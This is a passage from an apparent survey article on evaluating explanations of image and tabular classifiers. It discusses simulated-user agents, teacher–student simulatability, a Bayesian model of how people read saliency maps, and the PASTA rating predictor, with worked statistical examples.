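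Instructions also affect how people do the task. In a pilot study, Chen and colleagues described the importance scores in more detail, and several participants took a positive score for length to mean that a longer item would cost more. They followed that rule and ignored the feedback. An agent gets no instructions, so it can't misread them. People in the pilots also struggled with three or more measurements, so the final study used two, which probably made people look more like the agents than they would have in a harder task.

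### A follow-up with fraud analysts

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared agents with professional analysts who check online purchases for fraud, work that is very different from paid crowdworkers' pricing of imaginary sofas. In an earlier user study, the analysts had seen 112 details of each transaction and a fraud model's score. In some conditions, they also saw the six details that an explanation method ranked most important. Two of the methods, TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter, are designed for models built from decision trees.

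The measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, so lower is better. Each agent was trained on 1,000 transactions and tested on 500.

| Explanation | Fraud model alone | Agent | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% | 11.6% |
| TreeSHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% | 10.0% |

No explanation method significantly beat the baseline for the agents or for the analysts. Martin and colleagues take this as support for running agents first, but two null results can easily agree by chance when the samples are this small. The 90% interval for the baseline agent runs from 4.7% to 12.7%. The rows also cover different transactions. The fraud model alone lost 10.2% on one set and 16.4% on another, so some sets were harder.

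The researchers also checked whether the agents predicted if an analyst would call an individual transaction fraudulent. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the agents scored between 0.68 and 0.73. The fraud model's score alone predicted these decisions about as well (0.70 to 0.73). The agents therefore matched the analysts on average without making the same decisions.

An agent may also ignore the explanation and just copy the fraud model's score. Martin and colleagues argue that their agents did not, because every agent lost less revenue than the fraud model alone. But the agent with no explanation also improved on the fraud model, presumably by using the transaction details. The lower losses therefore rule out pure copying, but they don't show that the agents used the explanations.

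Once the agents exist, trying a new study design takes very little effort. Martin and colleagues retrained them without the transaction details, using only the score and the six highlighted features. The loss hardly changed with TreeInterpreter (7.2%) but rose to 15.2% with LIME. Analysts might therefore save time by reading a short TreeInterpreter summary instead of 112 transaction details, though only a study with analysts could confirm this.

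### From tables to images

All of these comparisons used tabular data, in which each explanation is a short list of numbers. *Simulated User Studies for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Plumb and colleagues, 2021) left open which kind of agent to use for images. The 2022 paper has only a small image experiment in an appendix.

That experiment was based on *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), in which 54 participants looked at photographs of dogs, a classifier's predictions of their breeds, and saliency maps, then judged whether the classifier was ready to be sold. Some of the classifiers had faults, such as training on wrong labels. Chen and colleagues trained convolutional agents to detect this fault. An agent given the photographs and predictions was right more than 95% of the time, since a classifier trained on wrong labels gets the breeds wrong. An agent given the photographs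 and saliency maps was right only 50–65% of the time. This matches the human results, because people had also relied on the predictions to find this fault. However, the agent given the maps was not given the predictions, so the experiment can't show whether maps help a reviewer who already has the predictions.

A fuller image version would start with forward simulation, in which the agent predicts what the classifier will answer for a given photograph. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. Chen and colleagues suggest adding the saliency map as a fourth, so the agent receives a 224 × 224 × 4 grid. The agent can be a convolutional network or a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how they relate. The training label is the classifier's output.

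The agent's input and its similarity to the classifier both affect the result. Giving the agent the coloured overlay would imitate a participant more fairly than giving it the raw map scores, because nobody could read those exact values off a heatmap. The agent should also not resemble the classifier too closely. If both have the same architecture and earlier training, the agent may predict the classifier's outputs so well from the photograph alone that a map can add little.

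The experiment also needs controls:

- **No map.** The agent has the same design, but its fourth channel is blank. This is the no-explanation baseline.
- **Shuffled maps.** Each photograph comes with the map of another photograph, during both training and testing. These maps look realistic but contain nothing about the photograph they accompany. If this agent gains as much as the one with real maps, the gain has nothing to do with what the maps show.
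- **Maps shuffled within each predicted class.** A photograph that the classifier calls a horse gets the map of another photograph that it calls a horse. If the gain survives, something about the general look of the maps gives away the answer. This could have happened in the cat and horse study by Alqaraawi and colleagues, where maps were nearly blank when the network missed the animal.

### A worked example

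Suppose that the agent without maps correctly predicts the classifier's output for 350 of 500 test images (70%), and the agent with maps does so for 390 (78%). The gain is 8 percentage points. If each agent had its own separate sample of 500 images, the standard error of the gain would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{500} + \frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{500}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of 8, so it runs from about 3 to 13 points. The maps almost certainly help this agent, but the benefit could be small or large.

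Normally both agents would see the same 500 images, and a paired test makes use of this. Some images are easy for both agents and some are hard for both. These images don't help to tell the agents apart, but in the calculation above they still add noise. A paired test counts how often one agent was right and the other was wrong:

| | Right without map | Wrong without map |
|---|---|---|
| Right with map | 320 | 70 |
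| Wrong with map | 30 | 80 |

The map rescued 70 predictions and spoiled 30, a net gain of 40 out of 500, which is the same 8 points. With $b = 70$, $c = 30$ and $n = 500$, the standard error is now

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.020$$

and the interval narrows to about 4 to 12 points. The improvement comes from the agents' tendency to succeed and fail on the same images. If their errors were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on about 194 images rather than 100, and the paired interval would be as wide as the first one.

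A researcher can also examine the 30 spoiled predictions to find out what kind of map misleads the agent.

Suppose a third agent, with shuffled maps, scores 71%. The real maps then beat the shuffled ones by 7 points, so nearly all of the original 8-point gain depends on having the right map for each image. If the third agent had scored 77%, only 1 of those 8 points would have depended on it.

Both intervals account only for the random choice of test images. The same network can also reach a different accuracy if it starts training from different random weights. Researchers should therefore train several agents for each condition and report how much their accuracy varies.

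Real effects may be smaller than 8 points. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019), 26 graduate students learned to tell similar image categories apart. They averaged 71.1% with no explanations and 74.3% when the feedback during training included Grad-CAM maps. With 500 images, a gain of 3 points would be too small to distinguish from zero under either calculation above.

### Testing without the explanation

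An agent that sees maps during the test can benefit from them even if they are useless as explanations. For example, a method could colour the top-left corner of the image whenever the classifier answers "cat" and the top-right corner whenever it answers "horse". The agent would soon predict every answer, although the maps show nothing about how the classifier reached it.

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) solved this by removing the explanations before the test. They call the model being explained the teacher and the agent the student. The student trains on examples of the teacher's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicts the teacher's outputs for new examples with no explanations. An explanation can help only if the student learns something from it that applies to new cases.

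If $f_T(x)$ is the teacher's output for input $x$ and $f_S(x)$ is the student's prediction of it, the student's accuracy is the share of inputs on which they agree:

$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\big]$$

The value of the explanations is the difference between two students. One trained on a dataset $\hat{E}$ that includes explanations, and the other on a dataset $\hat{D}$ that doesn't:

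$$\text{gain} = A(f_{S,\hat{E}}, f_T) - A(f_{S,\hat{D}}, f_T)$$

A student needs a way to learn from explanations that it won't have after training. One option uses attention, the weights with which a network combines information from different parts of its input. Training penalizes the student when its attention falls on different words from those the explanation highlights. Another option is to train the student to predict both the teacher's output and the highlighted words.

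Pruthi and colleagues tested this on film reviews, where the teacher decided whether each review was positive or negative. These are the accuracies of one type of student after 1,000 reviews with the attention penalty:

| Explanation during training | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.5% |
| Random words | 90.6% |
| Trick that encodes the answer | 82.8% |
| LIME | 91.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 92.6% |
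| Teacher's attention | 93.9% |

The trick highlighted the first words of a review when the teacher's answer was positive and the next few when it was negative. It would get a perfect score in some tests that show explanations to the student, but here it made the student worse. The ranking of methods was very stable across different settings of one type of student, with an average rank correlation of 0.95. The average fell to 0.52 across different types of student and ways of learning, so a ranking from a single student is not very trustworthy.

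The method that helped the automated students most gave people no visible advantage over random highlighting. Pruthi and colleagues gave 30 crowdworkers 40 reviews with highlighted words and the teacher's answers, then asked them to predict the teacher's answers for 20 new reviews without highlighting. Accuracy was 69.0% after training with attention, 68.0% with LIME and 75.0% with random highlighting. With only about ten people per group, none of the differences was statistically significant.

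### Students that learn from image maps

Teacher–student evaluation is the closest automatic counterpart to the wolf, leaf and fox experiments by Colin and colleagues, because those experiments also showed people maps during practice and removed them for the test. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) applied this kind of evaluation to images. The teacher was a vision transformer that sorts small CIFAR-100 photographs into 100 categories with 89% accuracy.

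Each student learned by minimising the sum of two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{student}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}\big(S(x), T(x)\big) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}\big(E_S(S,x), E_T(T,x)\big)$$

The first term measures how far the student's prediction $S(x)$ is from the teacher's output $T(x)$, and the second measures how far the map of the student's decision, $E_S$, is from the map of the teacher's decision, $E_T$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term and is 0 for the baseline student.

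The researchers also introduced SMaT, a method that learns to produce maps that teach well. A vision transformer has many attention components, and SMaT gives each one a weight. The student takes a training step using the current maps, and SMaT then adjusts the weights to make the student better at predicting the teacher's outputs without maps. The teacher never changes.

Each figure below is the median accuracy of five students, as a percentage.

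| Maps during training | 2,250 images | 4,500 images | 9,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| Plain gradient | 81.0 | 84.0 | 85.1 |
| Gradient × input | 80.9 | 84.0 | 85.3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 80.2 | 83.4 | 85.0 |
| Attention, all layers | 82.5 | 84.8 | 85.9 |
| SMaT | 83.1 | 85.4 | 86.0 |

The best maps added 1.9 points with the smallest training set and 0.8 with the largest. The gradient maps gave no clear benefit, and Integrated Gradients made students slightly worse. Gradient maps may still be informative, because the map of the student's own decision always came from its attention, which may be easier to match to another attention map than to a gradient. SMaT also had an advantage because it is the only method that adjusts its maps to raise this score.

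Fernandes and colleagues then asked three volunteers to rank four anonymous maps of each image by how well they matched the way the volunteers would explain a similar decision. SMaT came first, ordinary attention second, and the two gradient methods tied for last, the same order as for the students. But the volunteers judged plausibility and didn't try to predict the classifier's answers, so the study doesn't show that maps that teach a student well also teach people well. Three volunteers, all of whom the researchers knew, are also too few to settle which maps people find most plausible.

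### Recent work with medical images and text

Most recent studies of this kind use text. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) applies the teacher–student approach to translation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compares teacher–student scores with scores from an automated judge that uses explanations to predict a model's answers. For explanations that list the important parts of the input, the two kinds of score agreed weakly or gave opposite rankings, so a method's ranking may depend on which kind of simulated reviewer is used.

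For images, *WeNLEX* (2026) evaluates written explanations of a chest X-ray classifier's findings. CheXagent, an existing VLM for chest X-rays, stands in for a human reviewer. The researchers ask it whether a given finding is present and count how often its answer matches the classifier's. They do this with the X-ray alone, the explanation alone, and both. They measure what the explanation adds as the difference between the match rate with both and the match rate with the X-ray alone.

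This approach needs no new training, so it is much quicker than SimEvals. But a written explanation often names the finding, so CheXagent could repeat the answer without learning anything about how the classifier reached it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines the opposite risk, that a language model used as a simulator answers without using the explanation.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) takes a related approach to chest X-rays, measuring how much five image models could add to radiologists' written reports if someone combined the two perfectly. Each model added something to the reports, and vice versa. The paper studies the models' predictions, not their explanations, but the same kind of calculation can be applied to saliency maps.

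### Why an informative map may still not help

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, made that calculation and proved a result that at first seems to rule out any use for explanations. They consider an ideal agent that knows exactly how likely each outcome is, given anything it sees, and always makes the best decision. Let $R$ be its average score, $X$ the image, $\hat{Y}$ the classifier's prediction and $Z$ the explanation. Then

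$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}$$

The explanation gives the ideal agent no new information, because a program computed it from the image and the prediction, and the agent has already extracted everything those two contain.

Real agents gain from explanations because they are far from ideal. In the forward simulation task, the agent without explanations improved from 82.3% after 16 training observations to 88.7% after 1,000. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the benefit of maps shrank as students saw more images. A gain therefore measures how much easier the explanation makes the task for a particular agent with a certain amount of training, and people find different things easy than agents do.

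In their medical example, Guo and colleagues imagined a doctor deciding from a chest X-ray and other patient data whether to order a biopsy. Using all the information perfectly would raise the average score by about 25% over a decision based only on how common the disease is. LIME or SHAP explanations alone would provide only a small part of this gain, less than a similar past case would. No doctors took part, and the human decisions came from a simple rule applied to radiologists' reports.

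Chen and colleagues argued in 2021 that an explanation has to contain predictive information to be useful. This is true when the explanation is the only source of the answer. In the furniture task, the measurements and price revealed little about the slope, so people could not have done well unless the scores revealed something about it. But this information was not enough for people to do well. The agent reached 99.7% accuracy with LIME's scores, while people got about three in ten questions wrong. People have to notice the relevant pattern, understand it and remember it after a few minutes of practice. Complicated explanations may widen the gap, because an agent with enough data can use extra detail that would be too much for a person to use.

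An explanation can help people who have other information even if it reveals nothing about the case they are judging. Guo and colleagues give the example of a general warning that a model is often wrong. An agent can't use the warning to tell cases apart, because it is the same for every case, but it may lead people to rely more on their own knowledge. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting words with LIME improved accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words improved it by 7. An agent would probably have found the random highlights worthless. A poor agent score is therefore a good reason to drop a method when reviewers must get the answer from the map, but a much weaker reason when the map is meant to make an expert look again.

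## Modelling how a person reads a saliency map

A trained agent can learn things from a map that people would miss, so its score is a poor predictor of what a person will conclude. A cognitive model is meant to predict that conclusion directly, including any mistakes. Yang, Folke and Shafto built one for saliency maps from two assumptions. The first is that people initially expect the classifier to decide as they would. The second is that when people see the classifier's map, they compare it with the map they would have drawn to justify each possible answer, and lean towards the answer whose map matches better.

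### Belief projection

Belief projection is expecting a classifier to share one's own judgement. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, with 631 people and photographs of everyday things. On each of about 150 trials, participants guessed which of two labels ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had given a photograph. The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the trials. Someone who always knew the right label, and assumed that the classifier did too, would predict all of its correct answers and none of its mistakes, and so be right on 33% of trials.

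One group saw no explanation, and another saw saliency maps with four example images, two from each category. The table shows how often each group predicted the classifier's answer.

| | No explanation | Maps and examples |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |

Without explanations, people's predictions were somewhat closer to the belief-projecting pattern than to random guessing, which would give about 50% in every row. The pattern was stronger when the two categories were familiar and easy to tell apart. Participants were then better at predicting the classifier's correct answers and worse at predicting its mistakes, presumably because they assumed the classifier found the same photographs easy.

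The experiment had 15 versions, so the researchers could separate the effect of the maps from that of the examples. Maps made people better at predicting the classifier's mistakes and, to a lesser extent, worse at predicting its correct answers. Well-chosen examples helped only when the classifier was right. A map probably works by showing that the classifier relied on something odd, which makes a mistake easier to imagine. This fits Müller's review, where maps helped people judge a classifier mainly when it was wrong.

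The researchers chose the examples using Bayesian teaching, which selects those most likely to lead a model of the learner to the classifier's answer. Their model of the learner was a modified ResNet-50. Its estimate of how helpful the examples would be predicted people's success when the classifier was right, but not when the classifier was wrong, which was when people most needed help. A year later, three of the researchers replaced the neural network with an explicit psychological theory.

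### The theory in three equations

Let $x$ be the image, $e$ the saliency map that the person sees, and $c$ a possible answer. The prior, $P(c \mid x)$, is the probability that the person expects the classifier to answer $c$ before seeing a map. The likelihood, $p(e \mid c, x)$, measures how probable it is that the person would have given $e$ as their own justification for answering $c$. Bayes' rule combines the two into the person's belief after seeing the map:

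$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{p(e \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(e \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

The sum runs over all the candidate answers $c'$ and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The likelihood depends on $s_c$, the similarity between the classifier's map and the map that people draw for answer $c$:

$$p(e \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\big[-\lambda(1 - s_c)\big]$$

The positive decay rate $\lambda$ sets how quickly a map loses support as it differs more from the drawing. It is the only number the researchers fit to the data. The exponential shape comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who showed in 1987 that people's tendency to generalise from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less alike.

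The similarity itself is cosine similarity. If $e_i$ is the classifier's score for pixel $i$ and $d_{c,i}$ is the score of the same pixel in the average drawing for answer $c$, then

$$s_c = \frac{\sum_i e_i\, d_{c,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i d_{c,i}^2}}$$

This is 0 when the two maps don't overlap and 1 when they have the same pattern.

In one trial, people without a map expected the classifier to answer "toaster", and the map convinced them, correctly, that it had answered "quill". The details in the following version are invented. The photograph shows a toaster with a curling white cable, and the classifier's map highlights only the cable. People explaining "toaster" mostly enclose the body of the toaster, while people explaining "quill" enclose the cable and the plug, which look a little like a feather and its nib. For simplicity, the image has three regions of equal size.

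| | Toaster body | Cable | Plug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's map | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Drawing for "toaster" | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Drawing for "quill" | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The similarity is $0.3/\sqrt{1^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.3$ for "toaster" and $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.7$ for "quill". With a decay rate of 5, the likelihoods are $5e^{-3.5} \approx 0.15$ and $5e^{-1.5} \approx 1.12$, a ratio of about 7.4 in favour of "quill". If the prior was 0.8 for "toaster" and 0.2 for "quill", the belief in "quill" becomes

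$$\frac{0.2 \times 1.12}{0.2 \times 1.12 + 0.8 \times 0.15} \approx 0.65$$

The result depends heavily on the decay rate. The same map would raise the belief in "quill" to only 0.27 with a rate of 1, but to 0.93 with a rate of 10.

With two possible answers, the map multiplies the odds of "quill" by $e^{\lambda(s_{\text{quill}} - s_{\text{toaster}})}$, so only the difference between the similarities matters. If people would draw the same region for both answers, no map can change the odds. This may be part of why maps didn't help with the kit foxes and red foxes, since most people would probably circle the head of either animal. The model fits that experiment only roughly, because participants studied maps beforehand and made their predictions without them.

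The equations don't include the map's faithfulness, so an unfaithful map changes the predicted belief as much as a faithful one with the same scores. This is appropriate because the modelled person can't tell the two apart.

### Testing the theory

Yang, Folke and Shafto used 89 photographs, of which ResNet-50 had classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. Each came with two labels: the true one and an alternative. The alternative was the classifier's own answer if it was wrong, or a class that it tends to confuse with the true one if it was right. A method equivalent to RISE produced the saliency maps. Different people did each part of the experiment:

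- 41 people predicted the classifier's answers without maps. Their average response to each photograph served as the prior.
- 65 people drew around the object named by the true label, and 72 drew around the regions they thought the classifier would have used for the alternative.
- 46 people predicted the classifier's answers with maps. The theory had to match their responses.

Without maps, people chose the true label 73% of the time, although the classifier had chosen it for only 34% of the photographs. The next table gives the average accuracy of people's predictions and the accuracy expected under the theory when they had maps.

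| | People without maps | People with maps | Theory, with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 86% | 83% | 84% |
| Classifier wrong | 33% | 47% | 45% |

The theory reproduced the pattern without any information about whether the classifier was right. Across the 89 photographs, the accuracy it predicted for people had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's actual accuracy. The researchers had registered their six main hypotheses before collecting the data, and the data supported all six, but they added the correlation later.

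The correlation makes the theory look better than it is. The theory's prior consists of human answers, and people's accuracy varies widely between photographs even without maps, so a model that ignored the maps would also correlate with the results. A better test is to remove or replace one component of the theory at a time. Yang, Folke and Shafto did this. They fitted the decay rate to 88 photographs, predicted the responses to the remaining one, and repeated this for every photograph.

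| Change to the theory | Increase in mean squared error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the map and use only the prior | 0.014 | 0.004 to 0.024 |
| Replace cosine similarity with the sum of pixel differences | 0.005 | 0.001 to 0.010 |
| Replace the exponential with a symmetric curve | 0.015 | 0.005 to 0.025 |

Maps changed people's accuracy by 8 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 17. The prior alone therefore has a mean squared error of about 0.035, so taking the map into account removes roughly 40% of it. The typical error for a photograph falls from about 19 percentage points to 15, a modest improvement. Some of the remaining error is chance, since only 46 people responded to each map.

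The symmetric curve was no better than ignoring the map. It gives similarities of 0.3 and 0.7 the same likelihood, so it would leave the belief in "quill" at 0.2. Its failure is good evidence that people favour the answer whose drawing looks more like the map. How similarity is measured matters less, because comparing the maps pixel by pixel kept about two-thirds of the improvement.

The drawings are the weakest part of the experiment. One group outlined an object, while the other guessed which parts of the image a classifier had used, so the two sets of drawings aren't fully comparable. The researchers also excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew for the true label, because their drawings were too far from the average. They reasoned that these people weren't paying attention, but some may have had unusual ideas about what matters in a photograph.

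### What the explicit model explains, and what it costs

Yang, Folke and Shafto object to using a black box to evaluate explanations of another black box. If a SimEvals agent does badly with a map, you can't tell why from its accuracy alone. In their own model, a map can fail to convince people of the right answer for only a few reasons. The prior may be too strong, the drawings for the two answers may be too similar, or the map may look more like the drawing for the wrong answer. These problems need different solutions. If the drawings are nearly identical, for example, switching to another saliency method is unlikely to help, and it would be better to try another kind of explanation.

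Maps made people less accurate on 33 of the 89 photographs, and the model can predict such decreases as well as increases. It starts from people's own answers, so it avoids the superhuman accuracy of trained agents.

However, those answers also have to come from people, and the researchers needed usable data from 178 of them to predict the responses of 46. For a single saliency method, showing people the maps would take fewer participants. The model can reduce the number needed when there are many methods to compare, because the prior and the drawings don't depend on the method. Testing 20 methods directly, with 46 people each, would take 920 participants. But all the maps in the experiment came from one method, so someone would first have to check that the theory and its decay rate also work for other methods.

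New photographs need new drawings and a new prior, and so does a new classifier if its different mistakes change the alternative labels. Outside an experiment, nobody tells the user which two labels to consider. Bayes' rule can handle more than two, but people would have to draw a map for each one, and ResNet-50 chooses among 1,000 classes.

The model also treats each photograph separately. It can't represent someone who looks at the maps for several photographs of wolves, realises that the classifier is responding to snow, and applies this to the next photograph. Saliency maps are most useful for this kind of discovery.

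### People who read explanations differently

Yang, Folke and Shafto assume that everyone interprets a map in the same way. Later models drop this assumption, but so far they cover tables of numbers instead of images. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud as they predicted a model's answers from five attributes, such as a wine's alcohol content and pH. Some explanations gave each attribute a signed score for or against an answer, and others showed only its importance.

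When the scores were signed, all the students more or less added them up. With unsigned scores, some remembered earlier cases with similar values for the most important attributes. Others guessed which answer each attribute favoured and then added up the scores, and a few looked for patterns in the scores alone. Some got confused and ignored the explanation.

CoAX, the resulting model, simulates these strategies with a memory of earlier cases. Recent cases and cases similar to the current one influence its answers most, and similarity again has an exponential effect. The researchers fitted CoAX to the answers of 335 other people and compared it with standard machine learning models. With signed scores, CoAX gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 73%, compared with 65% for the best alternative. With unsigned scores, the figures were 68% and 55%.

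CoAX has more adjustable parameters than the other models, though, and the researchers fitted it to only 18 answers at a time. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, CoAX did slightly better with unsigned scores (25.8 against 27.0) but worse than a small neural network with signed ones (25.7 against 21.3). Its clearest advantage is that it identifies the strategy a person is probably using.

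The results may matter for saliency maps because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, which leaves only unsigned scores. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that removing the signs could make maps harder to interpret. Testing this with CoAX would require an extra step that turns highlighted regions into named features, such as "ears". They also warn that CoAX is for generating hypotheses, and that firm conclusions still require real participants.

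The same team's other model, presented in *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), chooses between strategies by weighing the chance of being right against the time each one takes. In a test with 340 people, it matched their answers better than machine learning models did, even after the penalty for extra parameters. This trade-off might explain why someone would skip a saliency map when the photograph looks easy, but the experiment used only tables.

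All of these models start from the content of an explanation and assume that people can see it properly. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, describe perception as a separate stage before comprehension and interpretation. They showed heatmaps in three colour schemes to 455 people, some with visual impairments. People with and without impairments performed similarly, but those with impairments were less confident, and a colour scheme designed for accessibility didn't close the gap. Average accuracy was 51%, about chance, so the task could hardly have revealed a difference in performance. Their model describes the stages but doesn't predict a person's answers.

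### Predicting the drawings

Yang, Folke and Shafto acknowledge that their model would be more useful if a program could produce the drawings. The closest substitute comes from a separate team, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (*HSI*, 2022), who tracked the eye movements of 62 people as they explained in writing why a photograph deserved its label. The team then trained a network to predict where people would look, given a photograph and a label.

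HSI's predictions closely matched the human data, but they could not be used directly in the theory. The eye-tracking study used only correct labels, while the theory also requires predictions of what people would highlight to justify a wrong answer, such as "quill" for a photograph of a toaster. The team also trained HSI only on data from people whose eyes explored the image widely, because those people tended to write better explanations. The theory requires the expectations of typical users, including those who explain things badly.

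*Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler method, with only eight adjustable parameters, that combines a classifier's feature maps and gradients into a map resembling human attention. When the method was trained on eye movements from an explanation task, its maps had a correlation above 0.7 with human attention. But using these maps in place of drawings would be partly circular, because they come from the classifier that the person is trying to understand. If the classifier relied on something strange, the simulated person might already expect that.

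Alghetaa, Kornblith and Kar (2024), in *Evaluating the Alignment of Machine and Human Explanations in Visual Object Recognition*, used AlexNet, an older network, in place of people to evaluate maps from ResNet-50. They found that the two networks' explanations were similar, but planned to use human responses later. Researchers could test any of these substitutes by repeating the analysis of the 89 photographs with predicted drawings and measuring how much of the improvement over the prior remains.

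## Simulated reviewers that rate explanations

Many user studies ask people to rate a saliency map, for example from 1 to 5, without testing what they conclude from it. Researchers have automated these ratings with rating predictors and VLMs.

### The ratings behind PASTA

PASTA, which Kazmierczak and colleagues published in its final form in March 2026, is a rating predictor trained on their 633,000 human ratings. The explanations cover 1,000 photographs, 250 from each of four collections:

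| Collection | What the classifier identifies | Number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (indoor photographs only) | Type of place, such as a workplace or a home | 6 |
| Pascal Part | Animals, vehicles and household objects | 16 |
| Cats Dogs Cars | Cat, dog or car | 3 |
| Monumai | Architectural style of a monument, such as Gothic | 4 |

Fourteen of the 20 explanation methods produce saliency maps. They include LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and several Grad-CAM variants. The other six give concept-based explanations, which list named features, such as "wheel" or "beak", with a weight for each. Most methods work with more than one network, so each photograph had 46 possible explanations, of which people rated about 21.

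The 24 raters were 19 to 37 years old, with an average age of 25, and all lived in India. They had a training session first and weekly meetings to clear up confusion. They answered six questions about each explanation on a five-point scale:

1. Is it consistent with how I would explain the predicted class?
2. Can it be trusted overall?
3. Is it easy to understand?
4. Could a large number of people understand it, whatever their age, gender, country or culture?
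5. How much does it change when a slight alteration to the image leaves the prediction the same?
6. How much does it change when a strong alteration to the image changes the prediction?

Five people rated each explanation, and PASTA learns to predict their most common answer to each question. Kazmierczak and colleagues state that each rater annotated 147 explanations, but that would give only about 21,000 ratings, so one of the figures must be wrong or refer to something else.

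Using a small, trained group makes the ratings more consistent, but PASTA also learns that group's preferences. The fourth question asks about people of every age and culture, but the answers come from 24 young adults in one country.

### How PASTA scores an explanation

PASTA first lays the saliency map over the photograph as a heatmap. The image encoder of an existing VLM, such as CLIP, then turns the result into a list of numbers that describes its content. For a concept-based explanation, PASTA writes the concepts into a sentence and uses the VLM's text encoder instead. CLIP learned to give matching pictures and captions similar numbers, so the same predictor can handle both kinds of explanation. PASTA then adds the class label, and a small neural network predicts a score from the combined input.

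Only the small network learns from the ratings. Its training minimises a weighted sum of three penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = w_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{similarity}} + w_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + w_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{ranking}}$$

The middle term is the mean squared difference between predicted and human scores. The ranking term penalises the network for putting explanations in the wrong order, and the similarity term penalises it for predictions that don't follow the overall pattern of the human scores.

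The researchers tested PASTA on photographs and explanation methods that were both absent from its training data. This test is demanding but appropriate, because a rating predictor is mainly useful for scoring new methods. The table shows the rank correlation between the most common human answer and the ratings predicted by the version of PASTA that uses SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP. The last column shows how well a single randomly chosen rater matches the most common answer.

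| Question | PASTA | One human rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Consistent with my own explanation | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 2. Can be trusted | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| 3. Easy to understand | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 4. Understandable to many people | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 5. Change after a slight alteration | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| 6. Change after a strong alteration | 0.20 | 0.79 |

On the first question, PASTA's typical error is about one point on the five-point scale, compared with about 0.6 for a human rater. The comparison somewhat favors the human raters, because each rater's own vote helps decide the most common answer. But that can't explain the whole gap, especially on the last four questions. For the last two, the paper describes only the original picture and its map as input. If those are the only inputs, PASTA has to predict how the map would change without seeing the altered version.

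These correlations are for single explanations. To compare two methods, a researcher would average the scores over hundreds of images, which would mostly cancel out random errors but not errors that affect every map from the same method. If PASTA overrates large highlighted areas, for example, it will overrate any method that tends to produce them, however many images the researcher uses.

There is little evidence on how well PASTA ranks methods. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared PASTA with results from HSI, the network that predicts where people look when they explain a label. The HSI figures are the average difference between each method's maps and the predicted human maps.

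| Method | Difference from HSI (lower is better) | PASTA score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.442 | 3.113 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.703 | 3.150 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.890 | 1.846 |

The HSI and PASTA rankings agree only partly, although the paper calls them consistent. Both put Guided Backpropagation last, but HSI puts RISE far ahead of Grad-CAM, while PASTA scores the two almost equally, with Grad-CAM slightly ahead.

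### What people preferred

Raters preferred saliency maps to concept lists on every question except the last. They gave higher scores to maps from ResNet50 than to maps from vision transformers or CLIP, perhaps because researchers developed many of the methods with ResNet50 in mind. LIME and SHAP were among the methods that appeared most often in individual raters' top 12. FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers of a network, had the best ratings overall.

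These results don't show which methods are faithful. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured faithfulness by altering the regions that a map ranked as important or unimportant and recording how much the classifier's confidence changed. They did this with four kinds of alteration and calculated two types of correlation between the results and the answers to each of the six questions. The strongest of the 48 correlations was 0.11, so even the answers about whether an explanation could be trusted were almost unrelated to faithfulness.

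Flaws in automatic faithfulness scores may explain part of this result. But the raters had little chance of doing better, because they saw only a photograph, a prediction and an explanation.

Another experiment shows what happens when a method aims only for high ratings. RISE normally weights each of its random masks by the classifier's probability for the class. The researchers replaced this weight with a mixture:

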